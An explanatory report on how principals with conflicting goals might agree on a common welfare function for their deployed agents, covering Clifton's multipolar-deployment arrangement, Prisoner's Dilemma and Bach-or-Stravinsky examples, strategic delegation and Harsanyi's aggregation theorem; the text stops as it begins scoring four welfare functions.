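# Agreeing on a common welfare objective when parties have conflicting goals

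## The arrangement and the game theory it needs

Parties with conflicting goals can agree on one objective that combines their interests and have everyone who acts for them pursue it. In the simplest case, two parties settle on a function that both regard as a fair way of weighing what each of them gets. Each party then builds or instructs a representative to maximize that function, and accepts beforehand that the other may punish it if its representative does something else. Bargaining theory, social choice theory and the theory of repeated games each supply part of this arrangement. Researchers who study learning agents described the full arrangement.

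Suppose two towns share a river. The upstream town wants water for its crops, the downstream town wants enough water left in the river for its fish, and each employs a manager to operate its own gates. The towns could agree on a formula that combines the harvest and the catch into one score, and tell both managers to run the gates to maximize that score. If the upstream manager takes more water in June than the plan allows, the downstream manager may respond in July by cutting the electricity that the downstream town sells to the upstream town. The agreement needs this punishment because the towns still have their own goals, and the upstream town would take the extra water if it could do so without being punished.

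Each town is a principal, a party with its own goals that acts directly or through someone else. Each manager is an agent, which may be a person, an institution or a computer program. A principal's terminal goal is what it wants for its own sake. The formula is a welfare function, a rule that turns the principals' payoffs into one number for the agents to maximize. A joint course of action that scores highest on the agreed function is a welfare optimum, and departing from it is a deviation.

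### Where the formulation comes from

The arrangement goes back to a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considered several AI developers who each release a system to act on their behalf, and treated each release as a move in a game between them. To separate coordination from the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developer wants, he assumed that each system's objective captures its developer's values perfectly. He wanted the systems' joint payoffs to be the best possible by some suitable welfare function, and he wanted no developer to be able to gain by releasing a different system, given what the others have released. He suggested that the developers could achieve both by coordinating on systems that jointly maximize a welfare function and punish deviations.

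The idea is Clifton's, but the plainer wording about a "fair" welfare function and a licence to punish is Rohin Shah's, and it came out of a misunderstanding in the comments. Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, had drafted a summary in which both principals simply want to maximize the welfare function. That would make the game collaborative, with nothing to enforce. Clifton answered that the principals will in general have different terminal goals and that punishments sustain the equilibrium. Shah then rewrote the summary as he now understood Clifton. In the new version, the principals first agree on a joint welfare function that is "fair" to them, and the agreement includes a licence to punish actions that deviate from it. They then build their own agents, which maximize the function but also punish deviations, so that neither principal gains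 by building an agent that pursues that principal's own goal instead. Clifton replied that the new summary looked good, and it went into the newsletter.

Shah also wondered why principals who can coordinate this closely would build two agents instead of one. Clifton had already granted in his post that a single shared agent removes the enforcement problem, but he thought it unclear how likely principals are to build one together. Another commenter added that having many separate agents avoids a single point of failure and leaves no single principal in control. The two towns could similarly merge their water boards, but they might have good reasons not to.

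### Game 1: self-interest destroys a gain

Game theory uses a utility function to describe what a principal wants. The function gives each possible outcome a number, called a payoff, which is higher for outcomes the principal prefers. When outcomes depend on chance, the principal prefers the choice with the higher average payoff, weighted by probability. In the tables below, Player 1 chooses the row, Player 2 chooses the column, and each cell gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's.

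Game 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs come from the experiments in *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), with 3 added to each. The original payoffs run from −3 to 0. Adding the same amount to every payoff makes the table easier to read without changing anyone's preferences.

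A player always gets 1 more by defecting, 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Two definitions make this exact. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In a single round of Game 1, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that fails to be Pareto-optimal. (A lone defection passes the test, lopsided as it is, because any change that helps the player with 0 takes something from the player with 3. Pareto optimality has nothing to do with fairness.)

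An agreement to maximize, say, the sum of the payoffs would require both agents to cooperate, for a total of 4, compared with 3 or 2 in the other cells. In a single round, nothing enforces the agreement, because an agent that breaks it collects 3 and the game ends before the other agent can respond.

### Repetition and the choice of an agent

In a repeated game, the same players face the same payoff table every round and can base their next move on what has happened so far. A strategy is then a complete plan, such as tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy whatever the other player did last. A player who defects in one round may be worse off in later rounds as a result.

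For each round of delay, a player multiplies a payoff by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A player who gets 2 in every round, starting now, values these payoffs at 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). This is 20 when δ is 0.9 and 4 when δ is 0.5. The factor can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be another round. A player who defects alone in Game 1 immediately gains 1 whatever δ is, but later losses count for more as δ rises, so punishment works better on patient players.

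Clifton and Riché distinguish two games that principals play when they act through learning agents. In the base game, the agents act round by round and can revise their behaviour as they go. In the learning game, each principal moves once, at the start, by choosing which learning agent to deploy, and its payoff is its average reward over the long run. A long-run average gives no special weight to early rounds, so it describes a completely patient principal. A pair of agents σ₁ and σ₂ is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could have done better by deploying a different agent, holding the other's agent fixed. Formally, V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every agent σ₁′ the first principal could have deployed, where V₁ is its payoff, and likewise for the second principal. The arrangement aims for what Clifton and Riché call a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium, which is a learning equilibrium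 that also maximizes a welfare function.

In an example that repeats Game 1, each principal chooses among three simple agents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that plays tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat agents average 2 each. If one principal switches to a constant defector, it gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it averages 1. If it switches to a constant cooperator, it still averages 2. Two tit-for-tat agents are therefore in equilibrium, and they reach the highest total. But two constant defectors are also in equilibrium, since none of the three agents averages more than 1 against a constant defector. Repetition makes the good outcome possible but doesn't rule out the bad one, so the principals still have to coordinate on which agents to deploy.

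The punishment that tit-for-tat threatens can lower a player's payoff only so far. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In Game 1, the worst Player 2 can do to Player 1 is defect. Player 1's best response is to defect too, which gives it a payoff of 1. Each player's minimax value is 1, and no punishment can push a player's payoff below that in the long run if the player responds well.

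A second baseline, the disagreement point, gives the payoffs that the principals get if they reach no agreement. If Game 1 is played once, both players defect without an agreement, so the disagreement point is (1, 1), the same as the minimax values. The baselines still differ in meaning, since the minimax value is based on the most harmful thing the other side could do rather than on what would happen if the talks failed.

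### Game 2: the parties want different agreements

Game 1 hides one difficulty because there is only one obvious thing for "cooperation" to mean. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, complained that research on cooperation between learning agents had leaned too heavily on games like it. They proposed a small game with a different kind of trouble, an asymmetric version of the coordination game that economists call Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together and prefer different composers:

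| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. Once the players expect to meet at B, neither gains by going to S alone, so neither has the temptation that leads to the bad outcome in Game 1. But they disagree about where to meet, because Player 1 would rather have 4 than 2 and Player 2 would rather have 2 than 1.

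Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. Game 2 is about the smallest possible example. Older bargaining theory uses the term slightly more abstractly, for the set of payoff pairs the parties could reach together plus a disagreement point. Game 2 also fits that definition once someone specifies what happens when the players fail to agree.

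That is less obvious than in Game 1. If each player insists on its favourite, Player 1 chooses B, Player 2 chooses S, and both get 0. But Game 2 has a third equilibrium, in which Player 1 randomly picks B with probability 2/3 and Player 2 randomly picks B with probability 1/3. Their choices differ five times in nine, and their average payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3. Both players would do better with either matching outcome, but they still do better than if each insisted on its favourite. A principal who expects this equilibrium will therefore ask for more in the negotiations than one who expects 0.

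The minimax values are the same 4/3 for Player 1 and 2/3 for Player 2, provided that the punishing player may randomize and its target cannot see the draw in advance. A punisher who must commit to one action can hold Player 1 to no less than 2 (by going to S) or Player 2 to no less than 1 (by going to B). A disagreement point of (0, 0) can lie below all of these values because two players who each insist on a favourite are not playing best responses to each other.

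The asymmetry matters a good deal. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at B, and 2 and 3 at S, the players could toss a coin that both can see and follow the result, for an average of 2.5 each. As Stastny and colleagues point out, every welfare function that ignores which player is which would recommend the coin toss, so two principals with different ideas of fairness would still agree on it. In Game 2, tossing a coin or taking turns between B and S gives Player 1 an average of 3 and Player 2 an average of 1.5. Player 1 can object that either method lowers the total from 5 at B to an average of 4.5, and Player 2 can object that it still gets half of what Player 1 gets.

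Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for differences of this sort, over which welfare function to use in choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Such disagreements can do harm even when both sides mean well. Suppose one developer trains its agent to maximize the sum of the payoffs and the other trains its agent to maximize the worse-off player's payoff. The first agent goes to B, where the sum is 5 instead of 4. The second goes to S, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Both get 0, even though each agent did what its principal considers fair.

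### What the arrangement has to answer

The principals' choice of welfare function matters little in Game 1, because almost any reasonable function leads to mutual cooperation. In Game 2 the choice determines the outcome, because maximizing the sum of payoffs selects B and maximizing the worse-off player's payoff selects S. A principal who can work this out in advance has a reason to argue for the function that suits it.

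Agreeing on a welfare function does not change what a principal wants. A principal that has agreed to the sum in Game 1 can still deploy an agent that defects, and against a cooperating agent it earns 3 instead of 2 until the other side reacts. Compliance therefore has to come from the threatened punishment, or from something else that makes deviation unattractive or impossible.

Each side also needs a way to tell whether the other is complying. Clifton and Riché's agents see each other's actions but not the policies behind them, which are the partly random rules each agent uses to choose its actions. Each agent has to judge from the other's record whether a cooperating agent would plausibly have behaved that way. An honest agent that is still learning will make odd moves, and a dishonest one can try to defect rarely enough that its defections pass for such moves. Suppose the players of Game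 2 have agreed to take turns, and Player 2's agent chooses S in a round that should have been B. Player 1's agent can't tell from that action alone whether Player 2's agent is cheating or has lost count.

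## A rule for choosing an equilibrium, or a goal built into the agents

Agents can "maximize a welfare function" in two senses. In the first, the function is a rule for selecting an equilibrium. The principals use it once, before any agent acts, to compare the available equilibria and pick the one with the highest score. Each principal then deploys an agent that plays its part in that equilibrium, but the principal still cares only about its own payoff. In the second, the principals build the function into the agents as an objective, so that each agent itself prefers whatever raises the score.

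For the two towns, a selection rule produces a timetable for the gates and a list of penalties. Each manager still works for one town and keeps to the timetable because of the penalties. With a built-in objective, each manager cares about both the harvest and the catch, and would leave water for the other town's fish even if nobody were checking.

In the formal model in Clifton's post, each agent pursues its own principal's reward and the welfare function only scores the results, which makes it a rule for choosing an equilibrium. But his proposal that the agents jointly maximize the function sounds more like a goal built into them. Whether a principal can gain by cheating depends on which version the principals build.

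### A sum-maximizing agent in Game 1

Suppose both principals promise to deploy agents that maximize the total payoff, and the agents play one round of Game 1. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 4 and defecting gives 3. If the other agent defects, the totals are 3 and 2. So each agent cooperates whatever the other does.

A principal who secretly deploys a selfish agent therefore gets 3 instead of 2, and the principal who kept the promise gets 0. These are the payoffs to the principals for each choice of agent:

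| | Principal 2 deploys a sum-maximizer | Principal 2 deploys a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 deploys a sum-maximizer** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Principal 1 deploys a selfish agent** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has the same payoffs as Game 1. The agents no longer face a dilemma, but their principals do, and the only equilibrium is for both principals to deploy selfish agents. Repeating the game doesn't help by itself. A sum-maximizer that expects a constant defector to keep defecting will cooperate every round, and the defector will average 3 for as long as the game lasts, so unconditionally adopting the sum is not an equilibrium.

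The result depends on the function the agents maximize, though. An agent that maximizes the product of the payoffs compares 0 × 3 with 1 × 1 when it faces a defector, and defects. When it faces a cooperator, it compares 2 × 2 with 3 × 0, and cooperates. An agent that maximizes the lower of the two payoffs behaves the same way. Either kind of agent will play tit-for-tat if it starts by cooperating and expects the other side to repeat its last move, although nobody has told it to punish anyone. The product-maximizer does this only if the principals measure payoffs from the zero used in the table. Two product-maximizers that expect each other to defect will both defect, and neither will have a reason to change.

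A more deliberate remedy is to build an agent that cooperates only with agents that do likewise. Tit-for-tat does this in the repeated game, where it leaves a principal nothing to gain from a selfish agent. In a single round, the agent would have to know in advance what kind of agent it faced. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* reports a widespread intuition that players could cooperate this way even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they could observe each other's strategies or the instructions given to each other's delegates.

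*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) simulates learning agents that can predict each other's choices, and treats the principals' choice of agent as a separate game. When the agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, the principals' game was much easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, with mutual cooperation as the default. The principals' game did not become much easier when the agents played Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The simulations also showed a weakness in conditional cooperation. Against a conditional cooperator, a principal does as well with an agent that always cooperates as with a conditional one, and slightly better if the opposing agent sometimes errs. Simple learners that started as conditional cooperators drifted toward always cooperating, and cooperation began to decay after a few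 hundred steps because other agents gain by defecting against an agent that always cooperates.

### What "optimizing" means for an agent that punishes

Rohin Shah objected that agreeing on a joint welfare function is a heuristic, and that it seemed strange to assume a heuristic at the start and perfect optimality afterwards. Clifton replied that he knew of no good notion of optimality that is independent of what the other players do. There are many equilibria, so the players need a way to select one. They use the welfare function for this, and the principals choose that function so that each finds the resulting equilibrium acceptable.

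Shah then argued that once the principals settle on a simple welfare function, there may be no Nash equilibrium in which the agents optimize it. He also didn't know what it would mean for agents to optimize it if they must punish opponents, because punishment doesn't increase the function's value.

If the function is a selection rule, the course of play that the agents' strategies produce together is what maximizes it. Two tit-for-tat agents in Game 1 reach the highest total without either carrying out its threat. Carrying it out would lower the total, but the plan scores well because neither has to. Another commenter in the thread similarly argued that people need some measure to call one equilibrium better than another, and that this measure belongs to whoever designs the norms and need not be any agent's utility function. The account is less simple when agents make mistakes or misread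 each other, because punishments then do happen and the principals have to include the resulting losses when they score the plan.

If the welfare function is a goal built into the agents, Shah's worry still applies. An agent that wants the highest total welfare will carry out a punishment only if it judges, when the time comes, that it will do more good than harm, and the other side may doubt that the agent will follow through.

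His point about existence is also correct. In a single round of Game 1, the only equilibrium has a total of 2, so no equilibrium maximizes the sum. Repeating the game solves the problem for these payoffs, but not for all payoffs. If Player 1 gets 6 instead of 3 for defecting alone, the highest total is 6, and Player 2 gets nothing when it occurs. But Player 2 can still secure 1 on its own (its minimax value), so no equilibrium of the repeated game gives it an average of 0. Very patient players can sustain an average total of at most 5, for example by alternating between Player 1's lone defection and mutual cooperation, which gives Player 1 an average of 4 and Player 2 an average of 1.

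Clifton's reply works in this case only if the principals change what they maximize. They look for the highest score among the equilibria, which is 5, rather than the highest score overall. This is sensible, but it means his two conditions, the best outcome and no gain from switching agents, can conflict, and the equilibrium condition comes first. How much the principals lose depends on the game and the function they chose.

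Clifton also described a narrower arrangement for principals who cannot agree on the whole design of their agents. They could limit their agreement to how the agents bargain in the highest-stakes encounters. A welfare function would score the fairness of each proposal, and an agent that did not follow the fairest one would face a penalty. The agents would not have to value welfare to take part, as long as they expected the penalty.

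### Managers who pursue something other than profit

Economists studied the choice of an agent's goal in the 1980s under the name of strategic delegation. John Vickers published on it in 1985. Two years later, Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what an owner who cares only about profit should reward a manager for. In their model, two owners write contracts at the same time. Each manager then learns the other's contract and the state of the market, and the managers compete. A contract rewards the manager for

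απ + (1 − α)S,

where π is the firm's profit, S is its sales revenue and the owner picks α. With α = 1 the manager pursues profit. With a lower α the manager treats each unit as costing only α times its true cost, and so produces more.

They found that owners who want profit will almost never tell their managers to maximize it. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an aggressive manager frightens the rival manager into producing less, so each owner sets α below 1. Suppose the price is 20 minus total output and each unit costs 5 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give α = 0.4 in equilibrium, and these profits:

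| | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 sets α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 rewards profit only** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Owner 1 sets α = 0.4** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This too is a Prisoner's Dilemma between principals. Each owner gains by distorting their manager's goal, but both earn less than if neither had. The direction of the distortion depends on the market. When the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival's manager will then raise prices too.

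So a purely selfish principal may want an agent with some other goal, but this doesn't justify giving the agent a *common* goal. Fershtman and Judd did not let owners reward managers for the rival's profits, partly because such a contract could be illegal as a device for collusion. They added that allowing it would not change their main result, since each firm wants the other's manager to be cooperative but not its own. In the market above, two managers who both maximize joint profit can split production and earn about 28 for each firm. If one owner then switches to a manager who maximizes only that firm's profit, the remaining joint-profit manager cuts output every time the rival expands, because only total profit matters to them. Eventually the cooperative firm produces nothing and the selfish one earns the whole monopoly profit of 56.25. An unconditional built-in objective does even worse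 here than in Game 1.

All of this assumes that the managers know each other's contracts, since a secret contract can't directly deter anyone. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that outsiders cannot observe can still commit a principal. He argued that they leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged when it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the agent and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, such contracts can change the outcomes.

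*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the question to games played in sequence where both sides can sign secret contracts. In such games, contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Suppose that in Game 2, Player 2 sees Player 1's choice before making its own. Without a contract, Player 1 would choose B and Player 2 would do the same. Player 2 would like to threaten to choose S regardless, because if Player 1 believed the threat, both would choose S. An agent under contract to choose S makes that outcome possible even though Player 1 never reads the contract, as long as Player 1 expects such a contract.

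This doesn't help in a single round of Game 1. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium there, so the 2007 result doesn't cover it, and a principal whose contract is secret can write a selfish one. A promise to build a welfare-maximizing agent therefore works only if the agent can be inspected or the other side's agent reacts to what it does.

### One deviant among welfare-maximizing learners

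A built-in objective may also be a learning procedure that leads a group to the highest total welfare, even though no member knows that total. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Vade Shah and Marden, 2026) examines how one nonconforming player affects such a group. Its standard example is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for the ones behind it and nobody has a good model of how the turbines' settings combine.

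In their setting, the players repeat a game, and each knows only its own past actions and payoffs. Learning rules that use nothing else are called completely uncoupled. The games are interdependent, which means that any group of players can always affect the payoff of at least one player outside the group. Shah and Marden start from an existing rule that works roughly like this:

- A player who is content keeps repeating a habitual action and very rarely tries another.
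- If the player's payoff changes, the player usually becomes discontent and picks actions at random.
- A discontent player is more likely to settle on an action the higher its payoff there.

If everyone follows the rule and experiments are rare enough, the group spends nearly all its time where the sum of payoffs is highest. This happens even if no player cares about the others, because the players are interdependent and a dissatisfied player's random moves upset everyone else.

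A single faulty player can keep the rule from working. If one player acts at random forever, the rest never settle. A player stuck on one action can also lower the total payoff, even if that action is its part of the best outcome. Shah and Marden show this in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 0.5 if both cooperate and pays 0.8 to a player who defects alone. When they fix one player on cooperating, the other still follows the rule but learns to defect because its partner never responds, and the total falls from 1.0 to 0.8. In a three-player game, fixing the third player on its part of the best outcome lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.2. More generally, their first impossibility theorem shows that no completely uncoupled rule can cope with one stuck or random player in every interdependent game.

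Their second theorem shows that no completely uncoupled rule can both lead the group to the highest total in every interdependent game and ensure that no player in any such game can gain by switching to another rule. In the proof, a deviating player runs the same rule as everyone else but feeds it false payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the deviator enters 0.9 when it receives 0.8, and 0.02 when it receives 0.5. The group's procedure then maximizes a false total, which is 0.9 when the deviator defects alone and 0.52 when both players cooperate. The group therefore ends up with the deviator defecting alone, which actually gives the deviator 0.8 instead of 0.5 and lowers the true total from 1.0 to 0.8.

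Neither theorem quantifies the damage. The losses of 20 and 80 percent come from games built to illustrate the point, and they are of little use for estimating how much a real wind farm would lose. The theorems also concern a single rule that has to work in every interdependent game without information about which game is being played. In Game 1, a player who knows the payoff table can work out the other player's move from its own payoff, because it gets 0 after cooperating only if the other player defected. It can therefore play tit-for-tat without observing the other player's moves. Shah and Marden suspect that complete uncoupling may be too restrictive, since players who can't detect a deviant can't respond to one, and they suggest allowing communication or coordination. For the arrangement in this report, this favors conditional agents over relying on a shared learning rule to protect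 itself.

### When a selfish player gains by maximizing something else

A player sometimes does better for itself by maximizing an unselfish function. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies players who each choose a strategy assuming that the opponent will see it and respond selfishly. Economists call the strategy that gives a player its highest payoff under this assumption a Stackelberg strategy. It works well against an opponent who does respond, but it can fail when both players use it. In Chicken, for example, both players drive straight, each expecting the other to swerve, and they crash.

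Levi and colleagues replace the player's own payoff with a welfare function and keep the assumption about the opponent. They call the result a welfare equilibrium strategy, although a pair of such strategies need not be a Nash equilibrium. They consider a "greedy" function (the player's own payoff), an egalitarian function (the lower of the two payoffs), and a fairness function that penalizes the difference between the payoffs. None of them works in every game. The egalitarian function helps in Chicken but fails in their version of Bach or Stravinsky, where both meeting places give the worse-off player the same amount. The fairness function works in that game but does worse than the egalitarian one in another.

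Levi and colleagues' clearest case is the Tandem Game, where one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and each gets twice their own number minus (x + y)². Each would like to pick a high number while the other picks a low one. The numbers must be between −2 and 3. Two greedy players both choose 3 and get −30 each, while two egalitarian players get 0 each. When a greedy player faces an egalitarian one, the greedy player gets −6.24 and the egalitarian player gets −11.24. Switching from greedy to egalitarian therefore raises a player's payoff against either kind of opponent, from −6.24 to 0 against an egalitarian one and from −30 to −11.24 against a greedy one.

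This finding is narrower than it may seem, because the greedy player's mistake is about what its opponent will do. Two egalitarian players each choose 0.5 and get 0. A selfish player who knew that the other would choose 0.5 would also choose 0.5 and get 0. The greedy player loses because it chooses 3 and expects the other player to give way. Against an opponent who does give way, the greedy strategy is by definition the best one.

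Hutter found the opposite incentive in the same game, with agents that adjust as they play. He compared two learning algorithms: LOLA, which tries to steer the opponent's learning in its own favour, and SOS, which restrains that tendency. Two SOS agents earn more than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent. A principal does better with LOLA whatever the other principal picks, so the choice of algorithm is again a Prisoner's Dilemma. An aggressive agent profits when a restrained one yields to it, but Levi and colleagues' egalitarian player doesn't yield because it has fixed its number beforehand.

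Both running examples limit the result further. In a single round of Game 1, all three functions lead to defection because the player assumes that the opponent will respond by defecting. In Game 2, a greedy Player 1 goes to B and an egalitarian one goes to S. Player 2 goes to S whether it is greedy or egalitarian, so Player 1 gets 0 by being greedy and 2 by being egalitarian. But if Player 2 instead maximizes the sum, it goes to B, so a greedy Player 1 gets 4 and an egalitarian one gets 0. Whether an unselfish function benefits a player therefore depends on which functions the other side might be using.

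Levi and colleagues propose an algorithm that tries different welfare functions over many episodes and keeps those that bring the agent itself the most reward. In Chicken, it settled on the greedy function against a simple learner that pursues only its own payoff. Against a copy of itself, it learned to reject the greedy function and used a mixture of the egalitarian and fairness functions. Such an agent adopts a welfare function only as long as doing so benefits it, and its principal's goal never changes.

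## Combining conflicting goals into one function

Principals choosing a welfare function before they deploy any agents need a reason to prefer one formula to another. The best-known argument for adding payoffs together comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Before Harsanyi's paper, critics had persuaded many economists to stop describing social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, since nobody could say how to measure those utilities or compare them between people. Abram Bergson had recommended using any function that suited one's values instead. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that there is much less freedom to choose the function once decisions involve risk.

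### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are choices that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. It has four premises:

- Each party ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its payoffs.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too. If in addition some party finds it better, so does the group. (This is the Pareto condition, applied to lotteries.)
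- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ for two parties, with positive weights. Harsanyi's 1955 version used a weaker Pareto condition, which covered only lotteries that everyone finds equally good, so it allowed zero or negative weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with an example of dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for the two towns on the river. Each town has a scale on which its worst season counts 0 and its best counts 1. A season counts 0.6 if the town finds it exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of its best season and a 40 percent chance of its worst. The group's scale runs from 0, when both towns have their worst season, to 1, when both have their best.

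Suppose a plan for the gates gives the upstream town a season worth 0.6 on its scale and the downstream town a season worth 0.5. To find the plan's score X on the group's scale, compare two coin tosses:

- On heads the towns follow the plan, and on tails both have their worst season.
- On heads the upstream town has its season from the plan while the downstream town has its worst, and on tails it is the other way round.

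In both tosses, each town has an even chance of the season it would get under the plan and an even chance of its worst season. Each town is therefore indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition the group is too. The toss between the plan for both towns and the worst season for both is worth X/2 to the group.

To value the other toss, let w₁ be the group's score when the upstream town has its best season and the downstream town its worst. On heads, the upstream town values its season the same as a 60 percent chance of its best one, and the downstream town is indifferent between the two. So the group values heads at 0.6w₁. By the same reasoning, it values tails at 0.5w₂, where w₂ is its score when only the downstream town has its best season. The toss is worth half the sum of these two values, and setting the two tosses equal gives X = 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₂.

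This proof needs combinations such as the best harvest alongside the worst catch, and a real river may not allow all of them. Harsanyi's proof also assumed that the combinations it needed were possible, though he didn't state this until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless because the towns can rank seasons that will never happen. Mathematicians have also proved the original version without the assumption, but the algebra is harder and the weights are no longer unique.

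The premises do not determine the weights. In Game 2, B scores 4a₁ + a₂ and S scores 2a₁ + 2a₂, so B scores higher if Player 1's weight is more than half of Player 2's, and S scores higher if it is less. Both players can therefore accept every premise and still insist on their own favourite composer. They might set the weights by bargaining power or look for an argument that some weights are fair.

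Harsanyi's theorem also depends on its premise about probabilities. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, points to later versions for subjective uncertainty, where the probabilities are people's own degrees of belief. Combining the goals of parties whose beliefs differ is a separate problem.

### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Harsanyi believed his aggregation theorem supplied the missing argument for adding up well-being. Amartya Sen replied that the theorem yields "only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). The theorem's utilities describe how a person ranks lotteries, and its premises don't make them a measure of well-being.

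The gap matters if, for example, everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each then yields a total utility of about 4.5, while giving one person 10 units and the other none yields about 3.2. A utilitarian would call these outcomes equally good, but the theorem would support prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

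John Weymark, who formalized Sen's criticism, added that even the linearity of the group's formula depends on a convention. If a utility function ranks lotteries correctly, so does its cube, or any other transformation that preserves the order of the numbers. Economists prefer the version in which a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, because that version is convenient. With another version, the group's formula would no longer be a plain weighted sum.

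Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted the premises, he would choose policies by maximizing a weighted sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare. Harsanyi called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But his reply doesn't answer Sen's objection that the utilities might not measure welfare at all.

Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal reply. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, x₁ + x₂, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The group's utility must then be some increasing function f of the total. By Harsanyi's theorem it must also be a sum of separate terms, each an increasing function of one party's well-being:

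f(x₁ + x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)

If well-being can vary enough from one party to the other, this equation holds only when all three functions are straight lines with the same slope. So the utilities do measure well-being, and anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must maximize a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights remain undetermined. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the ranking can be extended. If utility is the square root of well-being, no such extension exists, and a critic like Sen can deny that there is one.

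In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the dispute is about what "well-being" means. If someone calls one cube "twice as big" as another, they might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She suspects that before decision theory "well-being" was just as indefinite about amounts, although people could still say which of two lives was better. On this view Harsanyi made the word precise by choosing a unit, and Sen was asking him to match a quantity that nobody had identified. She rejects Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach because it assumes such a quantity from the start. But she agrees that Harsanyi's theorem supports only *weighted* utilitarianism.

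Weymark (2005) has since conceded, in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he thinks their proposal falls short as a normative argument. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen about the logic but still value the theorem because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. If it is better for a person to avoid even-odds gambles with their own well-being, then a group that satisfies the premises must also favour the worse off.

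Principals negotiating over Game 2 can mostly ignore this debate. Their payoffs describe how they rank gambles, so the theorem applies to the payoffs directly, whatever well-being is. The debate matters once Player 1 argues that the unweighted sum is fair because it maximizes total well-being. That argument requires a common unit of well-being, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### Four welfare functions in Game 2

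Bargaining theorists have proposed several alternatives to the sum. In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the principals' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point, and M₁ and M₂ are the highest payoff each could get from any agreement.

| Welfare function | What the agents maximize |
|---|---|
| Sum (utilitarian) | V₁ + V₂ |
| Nash product | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the lower of (V₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) and (V₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂) |
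| Minimum (egalitarian) | the lower of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky function measures each party's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that party could have hoped for. The aim is to give both parties the same high fraction. Stastny and colleagues write the function as the gap between two ratios, which the agents minimize among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. For the games here, the result is the same.

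Take (0, 0) as the disagreement point in Game 2, and let the players toss a coin that both can see. If the coin sends them to B with probability p, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The functions then give these scores:

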